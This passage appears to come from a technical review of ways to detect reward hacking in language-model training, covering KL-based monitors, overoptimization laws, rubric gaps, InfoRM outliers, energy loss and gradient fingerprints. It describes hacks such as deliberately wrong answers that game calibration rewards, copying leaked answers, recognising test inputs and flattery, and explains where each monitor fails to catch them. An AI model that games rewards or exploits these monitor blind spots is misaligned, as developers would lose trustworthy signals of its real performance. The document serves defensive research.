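At step 20, a grader that required the right format would have recorded 28 more correct answers, even though the model was solving two fewer problems. By step 40 it was solving 30 fewer. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but the counts in its table add to 261.) Meanwhile, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, became rarer. In another model, their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first corrected the models' hesitation and then made them commit to their first idea,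 even when it was wrong.

How the reward enters the optimisation also matters. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that directly maximising self-certainty raised accuracy at first and then caused the model to collapse. Training was stable when the researchers used self-certainty only to weight the model's responses relative to one another. Direct maximisation still shows that a model can raise its certainty without getting better at the task.

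*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives two conditions under which minimising entropy is informative. The starting model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. A developer without labels can't check the second condition, which may also hold at step 0 and fail by step 40.

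A reward for stating confidence accurately can also be gamed. Suppose a model's reward is 1 − (c − o)², where c is its stated confidence and o is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a question that it has a 60% chance of getting right, an honest attempt with a stated confidence of 0.6 receives 0.76 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 receives the maximum of 1. Adding a bonus for correct answers removes the incentive to cheat only if the bonus exceeds 1 − p, where p is the model's chance of being right. A bonus of 0.5 would therefore be enough on this question, where the threshold is 0.4, but not on one with a 10% chance of success, where it is 0.9.

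A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated while the model gives wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They found that it can arise selectively on practical datasets when rewards are badly designed, and they give methods for constructing rewards that resist it.

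### Comparing the policy with and without the rubric

The policy's probabilities are more useful when compared with a baseline. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compare the policy's probabilities with and without the scoring rubric in its instructions.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained to answer medical and science questions. For each question, a judge checked the response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. Each subject had one training run with a weak judge and one with a strong judge. To stand in for the true reward, a panel of three frontier models applied the same criteria and credited a criterion only if all three agreed it was met.

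With the weak judge, the reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. The team also measured what share of the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit were rejected by all three panel members. In the medical run, that share rose from 39% to 65%. A typical error was to give full credit for meeting part of a requirement, such as naming a drug when the criterion also asked for its dose.

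Their label-free signal, the self-internalization gap, takes three steps at each checkpoint:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses with the rubric present, and again with only the question present.
3. Subtract the first number from the second and average over all the responses.

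gap = average of [log p(y | question) − log p(y | question, rubric)] / length of y

The gap is normally negative, because the policy finds these responses more likely when it can see the rubric. If the average log-probability is −0.60 with the rubric and −0.90 without it, the gap is −0.90 − (−0.60) = −0.30, so a typical token is about 1.35 times as likely with the rubric. If the gap shrinks to −0.15 during training, the policy has learned to write more like it does with the rubric, even when it can't see it. If the gap then widens again, training is pulling the policy away from these responses, even if the judge's scores are still rising.

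This works only if the responses written with the rubric in view remain good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two weak-judge runs. In the medical run, the panel scored those responses between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, at least 0.45 above the policy's ordinary responses. The 7-billion-parameter model could apparently follow the criteria quite well from the start when it could see them.

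In all four runs, the gap moved closely with the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. More tellingly, under the weak judges it peaked in mid-training and then stalled or reversed, while the judge's reward was at or near its maximum at the end. The peak of the gap came within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run. The team repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger models:

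| Policy size (parameters) | Panel's score peaks | Gap peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | step 250 | step 250 |
| 14 billion | step 200 | step 200 |
| 32 billion | step 400 | step 325 |

An outside benchmark with criteria written by physicians gives some further support. The 7-billion-parameter policy's score on it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Growing response length doesn't explain the pattern, because responses grew most under the weak judges, where the gap stopped closing.

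The evidence is still limited. The panel's score peaked in mid-training in only three runs, all with weak judges and each with a single random seed. In the run with the largest model, the panel's score was highest at the last checkpoint, so a developer who stopped at the gap's peak would have stopped slightly too early. The high correlation in the strong-judge runs is weaker evidence, because the panel's score rose steadily in those runs and would correlate with almost any quantity that did the same. The panel consists of language models, which might share errors with the judges. A developer would recognise a peak only after the gap had widened for several checkpoints. A widening gap means that improvement has stopped, which can happen without hacking.

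The method also assumes, but can't test, that the policy won't start writing hacked responses even when it can see the rubric. If it did, the gap could close because the standard of comparison had got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out by having their panel grade the responses, but a developer who needs a label-free signal may have no such panel.

A flaw in the rubric is harder to catch. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end. Panel members preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they scored 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including certain content,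 and less than 9% penalised errors or other faults. A policy that fully learned this rubric would therefore close the gap and still write long, inaccurate answers.

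## Does the distance between old and new outputs reveal reward hacking?

Distributional estimators measure how far the current policy's responses have moved from the reference policy's. They detect change quite well, but the distances don't depend on whether the responses are good, so on their own they can't distinguish learning from reward hacking.

### Tests for deployed classifiers

Engineers have several ways to test whether a classifier's inputs have shifted.

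The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numerical feature at a time. For each value z, it takes the share of the old data at or below z and the share of the new data at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between these shares:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 40% of 1,000 old responses have at most 300 tokens, compared with 25% of 1,000 new ones, and the gap is no larger at any other length. Then Z is 0.15. If both samples came from the same distribution, Z would exceed 0.061 only about 5% of the time, so the test detects a shift. An engineer who tests 20 features would get some false alarms by chance. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 20.

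Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features at once. A function called a kernel gives each pair of data points a similarity, close to 1 for near-identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic is

MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.2. To see whether chance could produce a value this large, the engineer repeatedly shuffles the points between the two samples and recalculates MMD² each time.

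A domain classifier is a network trained on half the data to tell old examples from new ones, then tested on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. Getting 560 out of 1,000 right is nearly four standard deviations above chance. The network's confidence also ranks the new examples from most to least unusual.

The last kind of test runs the deployed classifier on both samples and compares its predictions. If a skin-lesion classifier starts predicting melanoma for 12% of images instead of 5%, the images have probably changed. The test can use the predicted labels or the full set of predicted probabilities.

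*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these tests on handwritten digits and small photographs altered with noise, rotation, missing classes and other changes. The table shows how often each test detected the shift at the 5% significance level.

| Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
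| Comparison of predicted labels | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |

The test that compared the classifier's own probabilities worked best overall. With 100 new images, it caught 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Reward hacking often begins in a small share of responses, where such tests are weakest. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may work better when only a small share of the data changes.

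### Harmless shifts

A statistically significant result shows that the data have changed, but the change may not matter. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from angles between 0° and 175°, then gave it photographs of the same objects from the other side. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. The tests even detected a shift, also harmless, between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below one in a billion.

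To identify the harmful shifts, Rabanser and colleagues took the examples that the domain classifier most confidently placed in the new data and checked the deployed classifier's answers against true labels. This still required some true labels, though far fewer than labelling the whole sample. The size of the shift is not a good substitute for these labels, since Guillory and colleagues found that, on natural variations, distances between datasets predicted accuracy no better than average confidence did.

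A developer can apply all four tests to a language model in training. They could run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on response length, apply maximum mean discrepancy to vectors that represent the meaning of each response, or train a domain classifier on responses from the two policies. As an equivalent of the test on predicted probabilities, they could compare the distribution of the reward model's scores before and after training.

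That test did best on images but is of little use here, because training is meant to raise the scores. If scores follow a bell curve and their average rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be about 0.12, roughly twice the threshold for significance with 1,000 responses from each policy. The test would therefore almost immediately flag a run that was working perfectly. The domain classifier is more useful, since a developer with time to read fifty responses could use it to pick the fifty most unlike the old ones.

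Rabanser and colleagues also point out that data can change while a compressed summary of the data stays the same. They considered this very unlikely without an adversary, and did not offer their tests as a defence against one. An optimiser that searches for high-scoring responses is closer to an adversary than the random noise and rotations in their experiments are.

### Estimating KL divergence

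Developers who penalise KL divergence from the reference policy already have a distance to monitor. For a single prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The sum runs over every possible response y, and there are infinitely many, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a large language model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the standard solution of sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the probability ratio. If four responses have log ratios of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the estimate is 1 nat. Such estimates are correct on average but noisy, and an unlucky sample can give a negative number, though the true divergence is never below zero.

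A popular alternative, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds π_ref/π − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages zero and makes every response's contribution non-negative. A response with a log ratio of −1 contributes −1 + 2.72 − 1 = 0.72, but one with a log ratio of −6 contributes about 396, enough to outweigh the rest of the batch. Amini and colleagues show that this estimator's variance can be unbounded.

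Their own method uses the fact that the divergence for a whole response is a sum over its tokens. At each position, it calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, instead of using only the token that the policy sampled. They prove that the resulting estimate is never noisier than the simple average, and it requires no extra computation. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model, to write positive film reviews, their method gave the most stable estimates of those they compared.

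Better estimation makes a jump in KL easier to trust, but the jump is still hard to interpret because KL adds up over tokens and so tends to grow with response length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token response contributes 4 nats and a 2,000-token response contributes 40, whether the extra text is reasoning or padding.

### How true quality changes with KL

For a fixed reward model and optimisation method, true quality can vary regularly with KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 series. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure the gold score at any point.

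They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n:  R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method, with a describing the early gain and b the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats, and returns to its starting level at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone once KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for n up to 1,000, then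 successfully used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

A developer who knew a and b could stop training at the peak, but fitting them requires the gold reward. The developer also can't simply copy them from another run. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and so a later peak, and reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues therefore consider KL unsuitable for comparing how much different methods optimise. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

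In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty didn't improve the best gold reward at any given KL. It only made the gold reward level off earlier, much like stopping the run sooner. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, so the gap between proxy and gold grew. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A distance penalty also needs a good reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that if the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the trained policy poor, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy reward. Distance can also be measured in a hidden layer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports that early stopping guided by such distances beat a KL penalty with a standard reward model.

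### Later versions of the law

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these algorithms on a summarisation task, with models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

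Runs that could move furthest from the reference policy peaked after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as their KL kept rising. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the exact formula may not mean much. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the training loss and the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward poorly predicted the quality of its summaries.

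None of this work gave a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain from optimisation is at most about

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

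The intuition comes from choosing the best of N random draws. The best of N values from a bell curve lies about σ·√(2·log N) above the average, and selecting it shifts the output distribution by about log N nats. A shift of K nats can therefore gain at most about σ·√(2K), even with a perfect reward. The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and give no information about the quality of any others. Optimising beyond about log(pM) nats risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

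In this model, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful KL budget by only 2.3 nats. To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For a proxy with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while the square root of M explained 80.3%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so this test barely separates the two logarithmic forms, though results from larger proxies favoured the square root of log M.

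A developer would struggle to use log(pM) as an alarm level because p is a stylised quantity with no obvious way to measure it in a real dataset. With 100,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 11.5 nats if p is 1 and 6.9 nats if p is 0.01. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed reference policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

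### Equal distances for good and bad policies

Best-of-n sampling is an especially clear example of why KL can't identify hacking. Researchers long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for its divergence from the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. At n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats, but if a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every response is very improbable, as is usually the case for long text.

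The formula depends on n but not on what the reward measures. For long responses, choosing the best of 16 gives a KL divergence of about 1.84 nats, whether the selector is an oracle or a reward model that ranks responses by some irrelevant quirk of wording. A KL monitor would therefore give the same reading for a much better policy and for one that had not improved.

Hacking can also increase a lot while the divergence stays small. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses contain an exploit that the reward model always scores highest. Best-of-16 sampling selects an exploit whenever at least one of the 16 samples contains it, which happens 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, of the time. The hacking rate rises fifteenfold, while the divergence is at most 1.84 nats.

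Honest learning may well cost more than hacking. If a policy raises its rate of flattery from 5% to 60% and changes nothing else, its KL is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.95) ≈ 1.1 nats

A policy that learns to check its work over 2,000 tokens could easily reach 40 nats. Any alarm threshold between the two values would flag the better policy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A strict limit on KL restricts how far a policy can raise its average score if the reward model's scores follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of one point, raising the average by ten points takes at least 50 nats, by the same σ·√(2K) bound. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that no such guarantee exists when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

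The proof makes very large errors slightly more common by raising the total probability of responses with errors above some threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of these errors is larger than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward, however high t is. The KL divergence caused by this change approaches zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t² and c is 5. The table shows two ways to raise the average reward by about ten points.

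| Size of error exploited | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.26 nats |
| above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 0.005 nats |

The more extreme exploit is harder to see in the KL curve and occurs in fewer responses. A KL limit strict enough to prevent it would also prevent practically all learning.

This result shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the optimiser. The open reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* appeared to have light tails. The researchers searched for token sequences that the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. But the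 search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so more extreme errors may exist. A bounded reward, such as a verifier's pass or fail, can't have heavy tails.

Light tails alone do not prevent ordinary reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that quality can increase without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but only if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. It attributes the falling gold scores in Gao's experiments to errors that were not independent of quality.

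A counterexample from the same paper shows why independence matters. True quality follows a standard bell curve. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But a response with a true quality above 6 occurs about once in a billion, while a middling response with a total score above 6 occurs roughly once in a thousand. Selecting for very high scores therefore produces almost nothing but middling responses, and their average quality stays below 1 however high the scores rise. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the average approaches 1, because the better responses in the middling group need smaller errors to reach a high score.)

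### Detectors tested on hacked policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested distance-based detectors on hacked policies. The policies were small networks that controlled traffic, managed an epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient or played a video game. The team wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained policies of different sizes on them. Optimising five of the proxies lowered the true reward, and with four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly once the policy was large enough.

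One of the abrupt changes occurred in a task where cars join a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small policies let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger policies stopped it on the slip road, so the cars on the motorway kept moving quickly and the stopped car barely lowered the average.

Each task in the Polynomaly detection benchmark came with a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable. One researcher labelled the other policies acceptable or problematic based on their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones. The detectors had no access to these labels. They ran each policy and, at regular steps, compared its next-action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. This closely resembles comparing a language model with its reference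 policy token by token.

Two detectors averaged the distance over the whole run. One used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, and the other used the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. A third used the range of the Hellinger distance, which is the gap between its largest and smallest values. The percentages are the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, and guessing would give 50%.

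| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge | goals weighted wrongly | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge | speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge | speed used instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
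| Motorway bottleneck | goals weighted wrongly | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic | political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The range worked best on the epidemic task and worst on three of the traffic tasks, and a developer without labels could not know which detector to trust.

Even the good results are less impressive than they look. With ten policies, the 81% in the first row means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly. Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of problematic policies caught. They computed it using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task, the same score as flagging all ten policies.

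The epidemic results suggest a possible reason why averages fail. The larger policy differed from the trusted policy mainly by imposing restrictions earlier. If the two otherwise behaved much alike, a few large differences would barely affect the average but would widen the range. The same problem could arise with language models. A program might be ordinary apart from one line that recognises the test inputs, and that line would barely change the KL averaged over the program's tokens.

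Polynomaly used finished policies of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether a detector would identify when hacking starts within a run. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to discourage hacking, but warn that the policy would then optimise against the detector.

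## Do measurements inside the networks work better than measurements on the outputs?

In the few experiments that tested both, measurements inside a network identified hacked responses better than measurements of the text. But the internal measurements have a weakness similar to that of the text measurements. Most of them detect unusual responses, so they can miss hacked responses that are ordinary and flag honest ones that are unusual.

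Two good answers to a question can differ in length, wording, order and layout. KL divergence and other distances between outputs count these differences even when they are harmless. Each layer of a network turns the text into lists of numbers called hidden representations. A reward model's later layers might keep the features that matter to people and lose the rest, so a distance measured there could register a change in quality but ignore a change in wording. The policy's hidden layers may also show how it arrived at a response, even when the text doesn't.

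### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model has little reason to discard irrelevant detail. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* introduces one that does, called InfoRM. Its first part, the encoder, is a language model with an extra output layer. It turns a prompt and response x into a vector s of 128 or 256 numbers, drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depend on x. The second part, a small network g, turns s into a score. For each labelled pair of responses, training maximises

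log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) − β · [KL(p(s | x⁺) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(s | x⁻) ‖ N(0, I))]

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The second penalizes the encoder whenever the distribution of s differs from N(0, I), a standard bell curve centred on zero. The penalty would be zero if the encoder gave every response this distribution, but s would then contain no information about the response. Encoding any feature of a response increases the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if the feature helps to predict which response people prefer. This restriction is known as an information bottleneck, and β sets its strength.

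The bottleneck barely reduced accuracy. In tests with four language models, InfoRM was never more than 0.4 percentage points less accurate than a standard reward model on the kind of data used to train both. On RewardBench, which neither had trained on, InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate.

### Counting the outliers

To use InfoRM as a detector, a developer first encodes a sample of the reference policy's responses. The developer then calculates their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number in s varies and how the numbers vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

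D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This measures distance relative to the spread of the reference responses. Suppose s had only two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the average by 0.5 would have a D² of 0.25 if the difference is in the first number and 25 if it is in the second.

If the reference representations follow a bell curve in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The detector uses this distribution to compute a p-value, the probability that a reference response would lie at least as far out. In the example, the p-values are 0.88 and about 0.000004. The detector flags any response with a p-value below 0.01. For a vector of 128 numbers, reference responses have an average D² of 128, and the detector flags responses with a D² above about 168.

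The Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP, is the share of the current policy's responses that the detector flags. It should be about 1% before training. But the researchers discard reference responses that lie far from the centre, so that the rest fit a bell curve better. This makes the fitted distribution narrower than the real one, so the false-alarm rate may be above 1%. They also transform the representations in a way that makes hacked responses stand out more.

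There is a theoretical reason for using this distance. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in s, and the preference data leave some uncertainty about the weights. Under further simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that the lowest reward consistent with the data is

estimated reward − constant × D

A large distance therefore means that the estimated reward could be much too high, but it could also be right or too low.

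### How well the outlier test worked

The researchers trained policies from four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 15 sets of prompts. GPT-4 marked a response as hacked if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. For every model and prompt set, the hacked responses lay much further from the reference responses than the policy's normal responses did.

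In training runs with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's ratings of the policy fell late in these runs. The researchers tracked MOP on all 15 prompt sets for Llama 2 and on three for the other models.

InfoRM can monitor a run in which another reward model supplies the reward. The researchers used it this way for early stopping in a test on Llama 2 with two prompt sets. They also used MOP to choose β. MOP rose sharply late in training only when β was below 0.1.

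GPT-4 both labelled the hacks and rated the policies, so an error in its judgement could affect both results. The paper plots the separation but doesn't give rates of missed hacks or false alarms. GPT-4's three criteria describe conspicuous faults, which would probably look unusual. A fluent, relevant answer that cites invented medical trials would meet none of the criteria.

The result also depends on the distance measure and the network. In a test on Llama 2, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily when compared by straight-line distance, and the angle between vectors was no better. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacks. A developer therefore needs to train a reward model with a bottleneck rather than add this test to an existing one, although ordinary preference labels are enough for that training.

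### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, take their signal from the policy instead. For each token, the last layer receives one list of numbers and produces another. They define the energy of a list as the sum of its absolute values, and the energy loss as

ΔE = energy of the input − energy of the output

averaged over the tokens in the response. If a toy layer receives (3, −2, 1) and produces (1, −1, 0.5), the energy falls from 6 to 2.5 and the loss is 3.5.

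Energy loss rose during training in all four language models tested, largely because the energy of the output fell. Energy loss was especially high in responses that GPT-4 marked as hacked, using criteria similar to those in the InfoRM tests. People who checked GPT-4's labels agreed with more than 95% of them. The patterns were less consistent in earlier layers than in the last one.

The proposed explanation is that the policy has begun to ignore the prompt. A policy that discovers a template the reward model likes, such as a long and cautious refusal, can use it for almost any question. To support this, Miao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mutual information between prompt X and response Y, a measure of how much the response depends on the prompt:

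I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

Here σ is a positive constant and α is the average output energy minus the average input energy. α is therefore the negative of the average energy loss, which makes the first term the variance of the energy loss divided by 2σ². If energy loss rose by the same amount on every prompt, the bound would not change.

The researchers conclude that a rise in energy loss lowers the bound only while the loss is below its average, −α. They don't establish what happens above that level, where hacked responses probably fall because their energy loss is unusually high. Another of their theorems bounds the same quantity using only the output energy, which does fall during training. But a lower upper bound doesn't prove that the response depends less on the prompt.

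The direct measurements are more convincing. Miao and colleagues compared how predictable each response was with and without its context in three models, and found that responses with very high energy loss depended less on the context. They also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward, proportional to how far energy loss had moved from its reference level on the same prompt. On one general set of prompts, GPT-4 rated the Llama 3 policy trained with this penalty better than one trained without it in 68% of comparisons, and worse in 12%.

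Monitoring energy loss takes little extra compute because the policy calculates these numbers anyway. But energy loss rises gradually throughout training, including early on, when responses are usually improving. The warning sign is an "excessive" rise, and the definition sets no threshold for that. Some hacks also don't fit the proposed explanation because they depend closely on the prompt. For example, a program that recognises the five visible test inputs has to use the prompt in detail, and so does an answer that flatters a particular user.

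### Gradient fingerprints

Some hacks leave almost no sign in the text. If a prompt accidentally contains the answer to a maths problem, a policy can copy the answer and write plausible working around it. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, try to catch such cases with a method called GRIFT. It compares how the policy's weights would have to change to make each response more likely:

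1. Find the five layers that change the hidden representation most.
2. Attach a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to each of these layers. For each response, calculate the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the adapter weights.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection and scale it to length one. The result is the response's fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two groups with K-means, a standard method that puts each point with the nearest group centre.
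5. Inspect the 16 responses closest to each centre. The group with more honest responses becomes the honest group, and the other becomes the hacking group.

GRIFT therefore needs judgements on 32 responses at each checkpoint. In the experiments, a strong language model made these judgements in place of the human expert, without being told what the loophole was.

The maths and programming prompts contained leaked answers. In maths, the answer appeared as the problem's ID number. A response counted as a hack if the policy succeeded when the leaked answer was correct but failed when the researchers replaced it with a wrong one. The third task used multiple-choice logic questions, where a policy can guess, and GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

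On the maths task, the researchers compared GRIFT with grouping the responses by their hidden representations or by text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. They also trained a simple classifier on labelled hidden representations. The table gives F-1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Gradients (GRIFT) | Hidden representations | Text embeddings | Classifier trained on labels |
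|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

In the first three rows, both internal measurements beat the text embeddings, and gradients did best. By step 20, 92% of responses were hacks. K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so it could no longer separate the few honest responses from the rest.

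GRIFT scored about 0.8 on both programming and logic. A language model that read the policy's reasoning scored about 0.1 on programming and 0.4 on logic. But in the logic run, 78% of responses were hacks by step 30, so flagging every response at that point would score 0.88.

On programming, 55% to 59% of GRIFT's honest group was honest by the test with wrong hints, compared with about 9% of its hacking group. GRIFT clearly found a real difference, but its honest group still contained many hacks. The inspecting model correctly identified which group was which, but it labelled 94% to 100% of its sample from the honest group as honest, so its estimate of the amount of hacking was far too low.

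If a run contained no hacks, GRIFT would still label one group as hacking, because k-means always returns two groups when told to find two. The groups might separate algebra from geometry, or short proofs from long ones. An inspector might notice that both samples looked honest, but the procedure has no rule for that case.

Wang, Pham and colleagues also used GRIFT to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new responses and kept those with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned the policy on a subset of these responses, chosen at random, by GRIFT, or by TRACE. TRACE is a detector that cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the policy can already give the rewarded answer. The table shows accuracy on the real task.

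| Training | Maths | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy at the stopping point | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on random correct responses | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on responses chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on responses chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without the leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

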